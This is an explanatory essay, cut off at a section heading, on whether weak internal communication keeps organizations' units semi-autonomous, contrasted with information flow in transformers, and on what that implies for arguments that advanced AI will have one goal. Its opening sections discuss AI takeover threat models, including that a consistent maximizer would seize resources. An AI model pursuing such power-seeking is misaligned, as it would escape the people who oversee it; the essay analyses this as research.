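# Internal communication bandwidth in neural networks compared with human organizations

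## Why would internal communication matter to whether an agent has one goal?

Internal communication bandwidth is the amount of usable information that one part of a system can pass to another in a given time or step. In a company, departments communicate through emails, reports and meetings. In a neural network, components exchange numbers. The comparison matters in debates about advanced AI because companies and states are capable agents made of many parts, yet they rarely act as if they had one goal. A sales department wants orders, a legal department wants to avoid lawsuits, and the company ends up doing something that nobody chose. If departments stay divided because they can tell each other so little, a system whose parts communicate much better might not stay divided in the same way.

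The usual standard for having one goal comes from decision theory. An agent meets it if, given its beliefs, it always does whatever scores highest on one fixed ranking of outcomes, its utility function. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) points out that no physical system fully meets this standard, because exact maximization takes too much computation. Grace calls systems that push toward a goal without meeting the standard "pseudo-agents" and places them on a rough spectrum that starts with the thermostat. A system's place on the spectrum affects how dangerous it is. A consistent maximizer has a reason, for many goals, to take control of any resource that gives it leverage, but a pseudo-agent can bring about an outcome in a wide range of circumstances and still pass up an effective chance to pursue it.

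### The dispute over corporations

Some writers treat organizations as a preview of capable AI. Kuipers (2012) thought the risk of a robot takeover very small and argued that humans already share the world with artificial intelligent agents, namely corporations. Grace used the comparison to object to the standard case for existential risk from AI, which holds that superhuman systems will probably be goal-directed, that their goals will probably be bad by human lights, and that they will then probably take control of the future. She replaced "AI system" with "corporation" and found the argument about as plausible as the original, yet few people conclude that corporations will end humanity. One might answer that corporations consist of humans who can rein them in, or that they are not smart or coherent enough. Grace replies that the argument about AI then needs to include these points and show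 that AI differs. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the comparison to states, on the ground that the American and Chinese governments are more powerful than any company.

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argues more generally that agents tend to act less consistently as they get smarter, which he calls the hot mess theory of intelligence. He reasons that acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is a very strong constraint, which should be harder for a more complex system to satisfy. His evidence was a survey. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports that separate groups of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organizations, one group by intelligence and another by coherence. The entities that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence. These rankings are impressions, though,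 and a simple entity easily looks coherent because one short description covers everything it does. The raters may have judged how simple an entity's goals are rather than how well its parts agree.

Hägele and colleagues also measured AI models directly. They put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into bias, the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, the part that changes:

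error = bias² + variance

They define error-incoherence as variance divided by error, so 0 means the model always errs in the same way and 1 means its errors have no consistent direction. Longer reasoning was associated with higher incoherence on every task they tested. Model size had a mixed effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. A bigger limitation is that the measure doesn't show whether a model has one goal. A model with a single goal would score as incoherent if it had to guess at hard problems, and two conflicting goals could still produce a coherent score if the model always struck the same compromise between them. The results are therefore much better evidence about whether AI failures look random than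 about whether the parts of a network favor different outcomes.

Other writers think corporations are a poor guide to superintelligence. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, grants that a company can beat any individual at work that splits up well. Boeing, for example, can design a better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have done little more than pick its strongest player. The entry argues that corporate strategy is more like Go than airliner design, and that companies are often worse at strategy than their smartest employee. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* is compatible with this view. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, Bostrom distinguishes superintelligence based on speed, on quality and on the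 combination of many minds; corporations come closest to the last, but he reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for systems far more powerful than any present human group.

### The argument from communication

These exchanges contain only fragments of the argument that communication explains the difference, so the full argument has to be reconstructed. Arbital comes closest to stating it. Its entry contrasts a company, which must hire more people to talk to each other "across verbal barriers", with a paperclip maximizer (a hypothetical AI whose only aim is to make paperclips), which could work as one big brain "using high internal bandwidth". However, that contrast is about solving problems, not unity of purpose. The entry also notes that people in a corporation do not always work toward the same goal, but it does not connect this to the verbal barriers.

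The forum post *The UFAI among us* ("UFAI" means "unfriendly AI") argues that corporations pass information down a hierarchy well but up it poorly, and are even worse at combining small signals from many employees. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that corporations would be more dangerous if they were extremely well coordinated, but that their members only partly share values and they lose a lot to poor coordination.

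Put together, the pieces yield an argument in four steps.

1. The units of an organization can tell each other little. Speech and writing are slow, and much of what a unit knows never leaves it. The test is to measure how much departments, managers and agencies actually exchange.

2. This keeps the units semi-autonomous, meaning that each decides much of its own work by its own information and targets. A plant manager with a broken machine cannot wait a week for head office to understand the problem, so the manager decides. The claim is causal, and the question to ask is whether poor communication is really what keeps units independent, or whether separate incentives would do so anyway.

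3. The parts of a neural network can tell each other far more. Here one has to work out how much information the parts of a transformer can exchange, and then whether something else makes the channel scarce. There are three candidates: the network packs many features into one vector (superposition), it has a fixed number of layers, and it may divide into modules that exchange little. How much of the processing is in fact available to all parts is a further check.

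4. So the divided goals of organizations are weak evidence about networks. Whether one can go further and expect a network to have a single goal depends on whether better communication gives parts a single goal at all.

If departments disagree because they communicate badly, and the parts of a neural network communicate well, then we can learn little from studying departments about whether a network has one goal. The network's parts might still favor different outcomes for some other reason. To support the stronger conclusion that a well-connected network will tend toward one goal, one would also have to show that communication makes goals converge.

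The claim that slow communication causes semi-autonomy also looks shakier than the claim that people communicate slowly. Arbital's example of a company failing to act as one is an executive who gives up some of the company's profit for fear of personal legal liability. That executive may know exactly what the company's goal is, in which case a faster channel to the board would not help. *The UFAI among us* points to another difference between companies and AI that does not depend on bandwidth. A company cannot rewrite its employees' values, and an AI may not have that problem. Someone could therefore accept that organizations are a poor guide to networks and still reject the claim that communication explains why.

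### What a transformer is

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks built from a stack of layers that process text token by token, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) is useful for questions about communication because it follows the data that the parts share and describes how each part reads and writes that data.

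The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. That vector then travels up through the layers. No layer replaces it; each component reads the current vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. Two kinds of component write to it:

- An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. It gives every position up to the current one a weight, depending on how well the contents match what the head looks for, and then adds a transformed mixture of those vectors to the current stream.

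- An MLP layer (Ferrando and colleagues call it a feedforward block) works at a single position. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the stream, and each active neuron adds its own vector in proportion to the strength of its response.

If xᵢ is the stream at position i when it enters a layer, and h₁, h₂ and so on are the heads in that layer, then the layer does this:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + h₁(x₁, …, xᵢ) + h₂(x₁, …, xᵢ) + …

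x″ᵢ = x′ᵢ + MLP(x′ᵢ)

(These formulas leave out a rescaling step before each block.) The next layer starts from x″ᵢ. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one token at those probabilities. A run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one token. To write a paragraph, the model makes one forward pass after another, each time reading what it has written so far.

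Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the scores behind the final probabilities are a sum of contributions from all the heads, all the MLP layers and the original token vector. A component can affect the answer by writing something that a later component reads and uses, or by raising or lowering the scores directly, like a voter who never speaks to the other voters. Only the first is communication between components, and a wide residual stream makes both possible.

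Training adjusts all the parts of a model together. The training program shows the model text from a large corpus, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and measures the mismatch as a single number, the loss. It then adjusts the weights in every layer in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers usually train the model further with other signals, such as rewards for good answers, but an overall score still drives the changes. No attention head or MLP layer has its own target, whereas a sales department and a factory usually do.

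Training a whole network on one loss is not enough to show that the finished network has one goal. Shard theory, a hypothesis about how training forms values, defines a "shard" as an influence on decisions that forms during training and becomes active in certain contexts. A single network could contain many shards, which might favor different outcomes.

### Four properties of a channel

The claim that "the parts of a network can tell each other far more" combines comparisons of rate, delay, fidelity, and reach. Rate is how much a channel carries per second or per step. Delay is how long a message takes to arrive and take effect. Fidelity is how much of the sent information the receiver can recover and use. Reach is which parts can receive the message.

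A communication channel can do well on rate, delay, reach or accuracy without doing well on the others. A truck full of archive boxes moves an enormous amount of information between two offices, but takes a day to do it. A phone call takes effect almost at once, but carries only a few words per second. A memo can go to all staff, but half the readers may misunderstand it. So a network could have a million times a company's communication rate and still have a weakness elsewhere that matters more for the decision at hand.

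How far a message reaches can also depend on its direction, as in the hierarchy that passes messages down more easily than up. Transformers restrict direction strictly. An attention head reads only from its own position and earlier ones, and a layer reads only what the layers below it have written, so within one forward pass nothing travels from a late layer back to an early one. In a company, by contrast, factory staff who receive an impossible order can tell the sales office.

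### Integration and goal unification

Better internal communication could affect a divided system in two ways. One is integration, in which different parts combine their information so that it can shape one decision. The other is goal unification, in which parts that favored different outcomes come to pursue one consistent objective. People who say that a well-run team "works as one" tend to mean both, but either can happen without the other.

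Suppose a sales department and a production department have to agree on a delivery date for an order. Sales knows that the customer will go elsewhere if the goods arrive after June 1. Production knows that the line is full until June 10 unless the factory pays for overtime. The company rewards sales for signed orders and production for low costs. If the departments share everything they know, they can choose a date that accounts for both the customer's deadline and the factory's schedule, which is integration. But sales still wants June 1 and production still wants June 10, and each now knows what the other stands to gain. Conversely, two departments that both cared only about the company's total profit would have a unified goal, but if they communicated badly enough, they would promise a date that the factory could not meet.

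Even within a single agent, complete information does not guarantee consistency. Grace gives the example of an entity that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its treatment of oranges and pears is inconsistent and repairs this by valuing them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it now values bananas, oranges and pears equally but prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas. Grace suspects that such repairs succeed more often than they fail, but says she does not know.

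The other example is a language model that has to name the capital of the country where Frida Kahlo was born. One part of the network may store the fact that Kahlo was born in Mexico, and another the fact that Mexico's capital is Mexico City. To combine the two facts in a single forward pass, the network has to retrieve "Mexico" and write it to the residual stream early enough for a later component to read it and look up the capital. A network could store both facts and still fail because "Mexico" arrives too late or in a form the later component cannot use. That would be a failure of integration without any disagreement about the answer. A correct answer wouldn't show that the network has one goal either, because parts that combine their knowledge on this question might still favor different outcomes on another.

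## How much can the parts of an organization tell each other, and is that what keeps them independent?

Linguists have measured how fast people talk, so the claim that an organization's units can tell each other little is fairly easy to check. It is harder to establish whether this limit on communication is what keeps the units semi-autonomous.

### How fast people talk

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded 170 people reading aloud in 17 languages from Europe and Asia. All of them read versions of the same 15 texts in their own language. The researchers then multiplied two quantities:

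bits per second = bits per syllable × syllables per second

The number of bits per syllable reflects how hard it is to guess the next syllable of a word from the one before. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a press summary of the study, explains that one bit is a choice between two possible syllables and two bits is a choice among four. Basque has 4.8 bits per syllable and Vietnamese has 8.0, but speakers of languages with less informative syllables tend to talk faster. Information rates are therefore similar across languages, with a mean of 39.15 bits per second and a standard deviation of 5.10.

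At that rate, an hour's meeting carries about 140,000 bits:

39 bits/s × 3,600 s = 140,400 bits

That is about 17.5 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph on a company's website. The people in the meeting have to share it, because only one can usefully speak at a time. If ten people take equal turns, each sends about 14,000 bits. Even this estimate is high, because the speakers in the study had practiced their texts and the researchers left out every pause longer than 150 milliseconds.

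Ordinary conversation carries less. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, put it at about 13 bits per second in English, or 48,000 bits an hour. They used a language model to estimate how surprising each word is, given the 128 tokens before it. A word the model gives probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a word the listener could have guessed carries almost nothing. "Protein" is a fairly rare word, but it is easy to predict after "people need to eat more fish, which provides healthy". More than a tenth of the words in their recordings carried less than half a bit. The estimate depends on the model. If people predict each other better than the model does, they exchange less new information than this, and if their attention wanders, the figure could be too low.

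Bits measure how unpredictable a message is, not how important it is. "The boiler is about to explode" takes a second or two to say, but everyone who hears it should leave the building. Colleagues who know the business can also convey a lot in a short message, because it only has to pick out one of the possibilities they already have in mind. The limit on speech matters most when a decision depends on a lot of detail the listener doesn't have, such as why a production line keeps failing.

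Modern companies have databases, and a computer can copy a department's entire records to head office in minutes. But if a person at head office has to understand those records before deciding, that person becomes the bottleneck. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites estimates of roughly 10 million bits per second for what the human retina sends to the brain, and only about 10 bits per second for a person's total behavioral output. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the second estimate, by Zheng and Meister, measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person can remove per second. In typing, for instance, it depends on how many characters the typist produces and how predictable they are. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski dispute the estimate because it seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement.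 Reading a report is deliberate thought, so their objection doesn't change the limit for a manager who has to read one. A company can avoid that limit by taking the person out of the decision, as when software reorders stock by itself. The claim that organizations communicate slowly is therefore true mainly of decisions that have to wait for somebody to understand something.

### Links and handoffs

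A hundred people form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. If every pair met for an hour a week, each person would spend 99 hours a week in meetings. A hierarchy avoids this by leaving most pairs unconnected. A company with one director, nine managers, and ten workers under each manager has only 99 links, one between each person below the director and their boss. If each link takes an hour a week, the director spends 9 hours in meetings, each manager 11, and each worker one.

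The company saves time this way but loses information. A message between workers in different groups has to pass through a manager, the director and another manager. In a 40-hour week, the director has 9 hours to hear about the 3,960 hours that the other 99 people work, which is one hour of talk for every 440 hours of work. A manager who listens to ten workers for an hour each and then has an hour with the director must leave out at least nine-tenths of what they said. A good summary can keep most of what matters, but the manager has to choose what to keep without knowing which details the director will need.

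*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) models how these losses, which it calls control loss, build up across a hierarchy. If a fraction α of the content of an order or report survives each handoff, αⁿ survives n handoffs. Six handoffs leave 53% of the content at α = 0.9 and 26% at α = 0.8. This loss can limit how large a firm should grow. Adding a layer at the bottom multiplies the payroll by the number of people each boss supervises, but a smaller share of the new workers' effort goes where the top intended, so at some depth the extra staff cost more than they add.

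The formula assumes that every handoff loses the same share and that nobody skips a layer. In practice, a forwarded email survives six handoffs word for word, and a director who suspects trouble can walk down to the factory floor. The fraction α also combines two problems, since a subordinate may misunderstand an order or may understand it and carry out only the parts that suit him. Clearer writing would reduce misunderstanding, but surprise inspections would work better against selective obedience. So even if we knew that half of a director's instructions were lost on the way down, we would not know that bad communication was to blame.

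### Why narrow channels favor delegation

Economists and organization theorists have developed several versions of the idea that slow communication pushes decisions down to the units.

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, argued that complex systems tend to be "nearly decomposable", meaning that the links within a part are much stronger than the links between parts. His example was a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles in one room even out quickly, while differences between rooms last much longer. *Complex systems* (2011), an essay on Simon's theory, says that each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends only on their aggregate behavior in the long run. A cubicle, for example, is affected by how warm the next room is overall,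 but hardly at all by which corner of that room is warmest. Similarly, the people running a factory need to know how many orders the sales department took this month, but not who said what on each call.

Simon's idea shows how an organization can work with narrow channels between its units, by putting people who need to exchange a lot in the same unit. But it also makes a lack of communication weaker evidence that the channels are narrow. Two departments may exchange only one number a month because that is all they need, in which case a better connection would change nothing. The heat example also gives a reason to doubt that narrow channels alone keep units independent, since even thick walls only delay the point at which the whole building reaches one temperature. If two rooms stay at different temperatures for years, something must be heating one of them. In an organization, a separate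 sales target could similarly keep one department different from another.

Kenneth Arrow's *The Limits of Organization* (1974) adds that a communication channel is an investment. People have to learn a code before they can use one, such as the abbreviations, forms and habits of a trade, and they cannot recover the time and effort this takes. A code that suits one department can make it harder to talk to another, so departments may grow apart as each becomes more efficient, even if the telephone between them works perfectly.

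Bolton and Dewatripont (1994), in *The Firm as a Communication Network*, start from the time it takes to absorb a message. People process one type of information faster when they specialize in it, but then somebody has to absorb what the specialists send. Suppose one person needs an hour to analyze the week's sales and another hour to analyze its costs, while two specialists would need 40 minutes each. If the sales specialist can read the cost specialist's work in 10 minutes, the pair spends 90 minutes in total, compared with 120 for one person. If reading it takes 50 minutes, the pair spends 130 minutes, and it is more efficient for one person to do both analyses. Bolton and Dewatripont find that efficient networks are centralized and that people hand tasks to subordinates only when they are overloaded. In their model, there is less reason to delegate if the person at the top has more time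 or if messages are quicker to read.

Luis Garicano's theory of knowledge hierarchies (2000) links communication to autonomy most explicitly. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) introduces the idea with the example of ambassadors. A century ago, asking the government at home for instructions took so long that ambassadors could make decisions themselves, even about war and peace. Now a minister can call them, and they rarely decide anything major.

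A simplified version of the model works as follows. Line up all the kinds of problem a worker might face from the most common to the rarest, on a scale from 0 to 1. The worker learns to solve the kinds up to some point z and asks a manager about the rest, so z measures the worker's autonomy. Learning costs k for the whole scale, and therefore k·z for the part up to z. Each question costs q, mostly in the manager's time. If F(z) is the share of actual problems that fall below z, the firm wants the z that minimizes

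k·z + q·(1 − F(z))

The best z is the point where learning one more kind of problem costs as much as it saves in questions. Beyond that point, problems are so rare that asking costs less than learning. Suppose the frequency of problems falls in a straight line from the most common kind to the rarest. Then F(z) = 2z − z², and the best z is 1 − k/(2q).

| Situation | Cost of learning (k) | Cost of a question (q) | Kinds of problem the worker handles (z) | Problems the worker passes up |
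|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.20 | 0.50 | 80% | 4% |
| Questions become cheaper | 0.20 | 0.25 | 60% | 16% |
| Learning becomes cheaper too | 0.10 | 0.25 | 80% | 4% |

In the model, halving the cost of asking a question reduces the worker's autonomy, from solving 80% of the kinds of problem alone to solving 60%. Halving the cost of learning as well returns it to 80%. The model therefore supports the claim that poor communication makes units semi-autonomous, but only if the cost of learning does not fall at the same time. The worker and the manager always do what is best for the firm, and only the division of problems between them changes, so a unit can be highly autonomous without having a goal of its own.

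### Does cheaper communication reduce autonomy?

Bloom and colleagues tested the theory on about 950 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. The final version appeared in *Management Science* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014), and the 2013 discussion paper describes the data and results in detail. In 2006, interviewers phoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without approval from head office, and who really decided on hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. The researchers combined the answers into one autonomy score, then matched the firms with separate data on which technologies their plants used between 2000 and 2006.

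The study used intranets to represent easier communication, and measured them by the private data lines that connect a company's sites. It used enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems to represent easier access to information. An ERP system collects a company's records of orders, stocks, production and finance in one place, so a plant manager who loses a supplier can look up which customers the shortage would hit first. The theory predicts that intranets reduce plant managers' autonomy and that ERP increases it.

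As predicted, intranets were associated with less autonomy, by 0.188 standard deviations (standard error 0.090), and ERP with more, by 0.192 (standard error 0.087), holding constant country, industry, firm size, education and other factors. The opposite signs are the most persuasive part of the result because firms that buy one technology tend to buy the other. If modern firms were just more centralized, we would expect both technologies to be associated with less autonomy.

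The effect is small, however. If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.188 standard deviations means that a plant with an intranet has less autonomy than a plant without one about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the intranet made no difference. Bloom and colleagues consider the effects substantial, because spreading intranets to another 21% of firms would lower average autonomy by as much as a 38% cut in the share of college graduates would. But that comparison mostly shows that education has a small effect too. Most of the difference in autonomy between plant managers must have other causes. The estimated effect of intranets on the autonomy of factory-floor workers was also negative, but not statistically significant in the main analysis.

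It is also uncertain whether the intranets caused the loss of autonomy, because companies that want to centralize may install intranets for that purpose. To address this, the researchers predicted intranet use from differences in the price of data lines between countries, which should matter most in industries that rely on them heavily. The estimated effect was −2.771 with a standard error of 1.517, about fifteen times the simple estimate and significant only at the 10% level. Line prices were a poor predictor of which companies had an intranet. The usual test statistic for the strength of such a predictor is about 3.4 here, and economists like to see at least 10. Bloom and colleagues say that their predictors are weaker than they would like. I read this part of the study as agreeing with the theory on direction but adding little to our confidence in it.

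The ERP result also complicates the argument because ERP is a wider channel, on a broad definition of bandwidth, yet it was associated with more autonomy. It lets a plant manager see orders, stocks and finances from across the firm. Bloom and colleagues justify treating ERP as an information technology by citing a 2008 survey in which IT managers rated, from 1 to 5, what their systems did. Better information for top management scored 3.8 on average, while faster communication of information and directives from top management to employees scored 2.8. But the second question was about messages going down the hierarchy, and a shared database also moves facts sideways. The effect of a channel on autonomy probably depends on what it is used for. A channel that lets head office answer questions and give orders takes decisions away from a unit, while one that brings the unit facts from elsewhere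 lets it decide more by itself.

### When the parts want different things

The models so far assume that everyone has the same goal. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972) made this assumption explicit. It defines a team as a group whose members know different things and take different actions but share one payoff. A channel's value to the team is the amount by which it raises that payoff. Members have no reason to lie, so if messages were free and took no time to absorb, they could share everything they know and decide like a single person.

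When a sender and a receiver have different goals, a free channel between them may carry almost no information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on the sender's report. Talk in the model is "cheap", meaning that messages cost nothing to send and nobody can check whether they are true.

Suppose a plant needs new equipment worth between $0 and $1 million, with every amount equally likely, and only the plant manager knows how much. Head office wants to grant exactly what the plant needs. The manager wants $100,000 more, as a safety margin. Each side's dissatisfaction is proportional to the square of the difference between the grant and the amount it wants. The manager can send head office any figure, instantly and for free.

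Head office can't rely on the manager to report an exact figure honestly. If it believed the figure, a manager who needed $500,000 would ask for $600,000. If it then subtracted $100,000 from every request, the manager would add another $100,000. The manager can credibly report only whether the plant needs less or more than $300,000. Head office then grants the average need in each case, $150,000 or $650,000. A manager who needs exactly $300,000 would like $400,000, and both grants differ from that by $250,000. Managers who need less than $300,000 therefore prefer the smaller grant and those who need more prefer the larger one, so no manager gains by lying.

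Head office ends up with the answer to one yes-or-no question, worth about 0.88 bits, however fast the connection is. If b is the manager's safety margin as a fraction of the whole range, the largest possible number of distinct messages is the largest whole number N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1

For b = 0.1, N is 2. If the manager wanted only $10,000 extra, there could be seven messages, which is still less than three bits. At $250,000 extra or more, N is 1 and the manager's report carries no information. Crawford and Sobel show more generally that the sender reports only which interval the truth lies in, and that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided they settle on the most informative set of messages. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that such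 interval reports exist, and the theorem stands. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on cheap talk, full honesty is possible when interests coincide, and talk is useless when they are exactly opposed.

In the same example, head office does better by letting the manager decide. If it decides after hearing the report, its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about $176,000, whereas the manager would overspend by $100,000 every time. Wouter Dessein formalized this trade-off in 2002. So a semi-autonomous unit can arise even when communication is perfect and free, because the unit knows more than head office and has its own interests.

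This is a rival explanation for the facts behind the argument from communication, and Bloom and colleagues tried to separate the two. They point out that if delegation were mainly a way of coping with what head office doesn't know, both technologies should have led to centralization, because both would inform head office. Instead, ERP went with decentralization. The estimates also hardly changed when they controlled for the share of the plant manager's pay that came from bonuses (0.193 for ERP and −0.187 for intranets). This suggests that the ease of communication has some effect of its own. But the test is crude, as they acknowledge, because a manager's interest in a bigger budget, a quieter life or a promotion may not show up in the bonus.

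The cheap-talk model also exaggerates how poorly managers and head office communicate in most companies. The manager in the example asks once, but real managers ask every year and can lose their credibility. Head office can also check many claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which information is verifiable, so people can withhold it but not lie. In the simplest of those models, head office treats silence as a bad sign, so the manager reveals everything. Better records may therefore make a channel more useful even if they don't make it faster.

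### How much of the bottleneck is physical?

When the parts of an organization want the same thing, the limits on what they can tell each other are mostly physical. Engineers at two plants of the same company may both want to stop a machine from breaking down, but still take weeks to find out that one plant has already solved the problem. More time, a better code or a searchable archive would help them.

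In the budget example, a fraction of a second of speech is enough for the manager to convey everything head office can believe. The rest of an hour's meeting could carry about 140,000 more bits, but it adds nothing unless it includes facts that head office can check. On questions like this, the difference in interests limits communication long before bandwidth does.

Many organizations never settle such differences. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a company as a coalition of people with conflicting goals, and argued that it copes by attending to the goals one at a time. A company under pressure both to keep production smooth and to satisfy customers might do one first and the other later. Each department works on its own part of the problem, and the company accepts results that are good enough by several standards instead of ranking everything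 on one scale. This lets an organization act capably for years without a consistent goal.

Organizations leave conflicting goals unranked partly because attention is limited. A director with nine hours of meetings can't weigh every goal against every other each week. Ranking goals is also politically difficult. A company that permanently ranked smooth production against customer satisfaction would have to tell one department that it had lost, and the people in that department might fight the decision or leave. Faster communication won't lead a company to compare its goals if everyone has a reason to avoid the comparison.

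Limited communication therefore only partly explains why the parts of an organization stay independent. When communication is harder, organizations do seem to leave more decisions to their units, though the evidence from manufacturers suggests the effect is modest. But what people in those units want depends largely on how the organization pays, promotes and judges them. An intranet can let head office take over an investment decision from a plant manager, but the manager may still want the extra $100,000.

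## How much information can the parts of a transformer exchange?

Each component of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, where every later layer at that position can read it, whereas a message in a company has to be sent to somebody. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it.

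### From one component to another

Since each layer only adds to the stream, the stream after layer L is a sum:

stream after layer L = token vector + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + (attention₂ + MLP₂) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L)

For the question about the capital of Frida Kahlo's native country, a low MLP layer might retrieve "Mexico". The result reaches a higher layer as follows.

1. The low layer writes. Its active neurons each add a vector to the stream, and together these vectors stand for "Mexico".

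2. The vector stays. Twenty layers later it is still one of the terms in the sum, unless some component has added its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. The output weights of certain neurons point almost exactly opposite to their input weights, so these neurons may erase whatever they detect.

3. The higher layer reads. It multiplies the stream by its input weights, which measures how far the stream points in the directions that the layer responds to.

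Suppose a stream has three dimensions. The low layer writes (2, 0, 0) for "Mexico" and another component writes (0, 5, 0), so the stream is (2, 5, 0). A reader with input weights (1, 0, 0) gets 1×2 + 0×5 + 0×0 = 2, which is exactly what the low layer wrote. If the other component had written (1, 5, 0), the reader would get 3, with no way to separate the 2 for "Mexico" from the other 1. If a third component added (−2, 0, 0) to the original stream, it would cancel the low layer's output and the reader would get 0.

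The connection between two components depends on whether one reads from the directions the other writes to. Elhage and colleagues multiply the sender's output weights by the receiver's input weights and call the product "virtual weights", because it acts like a direct connection between the two. If the product is zero, nothing passes directly from one to the other, even though both use the same residual stream. A layer can therefore send information to a single later layer by writing to directions that no other layer reads.

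### Between positions

An MLP layer can only use what is in the stream at its own position. If the network retrieves "Mexico" at the word "Kahlo" but has to answer at the end of the question, an attention head must carry the information across. Elhage and colleagues separate this into where the head reads and what it moves. The weights that the head gives to the positions settle where. They add up to 1, so what it moves is an average of one slice from each stream:

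head output at position i = W_O × (Aᵢ₁W_V x₁ + Aᵢ₂W_V x₂ + … + AᵢᵢW_V xᵢ)

Here Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, W_V selects the slice that the head reads, and W_O sets the directions in which the head writes.

The averaging limits how much information each head can deliver. A head that gives "Kahlo" a weight of 0.97 receives an almost clean copy of that word's slice. A head that spreads its weight evenly over 100 words receives 1% of each word's slice, and it usually cannot recover any single slice from the blend. Even when a model reads a thousand tokens, each head delivers only one blend of their streams to each position.

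### Half an hour of speech per token

The nominal capacity of a channel is the number of bits it could hold if every digit carried information. For a stream with 4,096 dimensions, the width of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, stored at 16 bits per number, it is

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits per token at each layer

Coupé and colleagues measured a rate of 39 bits per second for reading aloud. At that rate, a person would need 28 minutes to speak the roughly 65,500 bits in one residual stream vector. A text of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 such vectors at each layer, and speaking them all would take more than 19 days without a break. Multiplying again by the number of layers would overcount, because most of what the stream contains at layer 20 was already there at layer 19.

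The network also exchanges this information quickly. If a model with 32 layers generates 50 tokens per second, each layer takes about 0.6 milliseconds.

### Why the usable amount is smaller

Networks do not need all 16 bits of each number, and engineers routinely quantize numbers to 4 bits to make models cheaper to run. Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, explains that the main obstacle is a handful of extreme values. Each group of numbers shares one scale, set by the largest number in the group. If the steps run from −7 to 7 and the largest value is 70, each step is worth 10, so everything between −5 and 5 rounds to zero. This problem is common because a few dimensions in language models consistently have much larger values than the rest, according to *PLoQ* (2026). Engineers can rotate the vector before rounding to spread the extreme value over many dimensions. They also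 rotate the weights to match, so that the layer still computes the same thing.

With such care, the loss from rounding can be very small. *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with 4-bit keys and values, the numbers that attention heads read from earlier positions. Average scores fell from 67.69 to 67.27 in one model and from 73.15 to 72.74 in the other. If 4 bits per number are enough, a vector of 4,096 numbers carries at most 16,384 bits, as much information as seven minutes of speech. This limit applies only to what components read. In the 4-bit system that *DualQuant* (2026) describes, the additions to the residual stream stay at 16 bits per number.

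Dimensions can also repeat each other. If two numbers in a vector always rise and fall together, the second adds nothing. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured this with the effective rank, which counts how many independent directions a set of vectors really uses. If pₖ is the share of direction k in the total strength of all directions, then

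effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Effective rank measures how many directions a set of vectors uses and how evenly it uses them. Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. Wang and colleagues measured 10 million vectors from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the effective rank was around 90% of the width for the residual stream and about 60% for the outputs of attention layers. They then kept only the strongest directions and tested how well the model still predicted text. Recovering 99% of the performance lost by deleting the stream took 96.9% of its directions, while the same test on attention outputs took 39.1%.

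So correlation reduces the stream's nominal capacity only slightly, but it matters more for what attention heads add to the stream. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) likewise finds that the attention heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model read low-dimensional input. It uses stable rank, a stricter measure that compares the total energy of the vectors with the energy of their strongest direction. One dominant direction can make the stable rank low even if hundreds of weaker ones carry information.

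### How much text fits into one vector?

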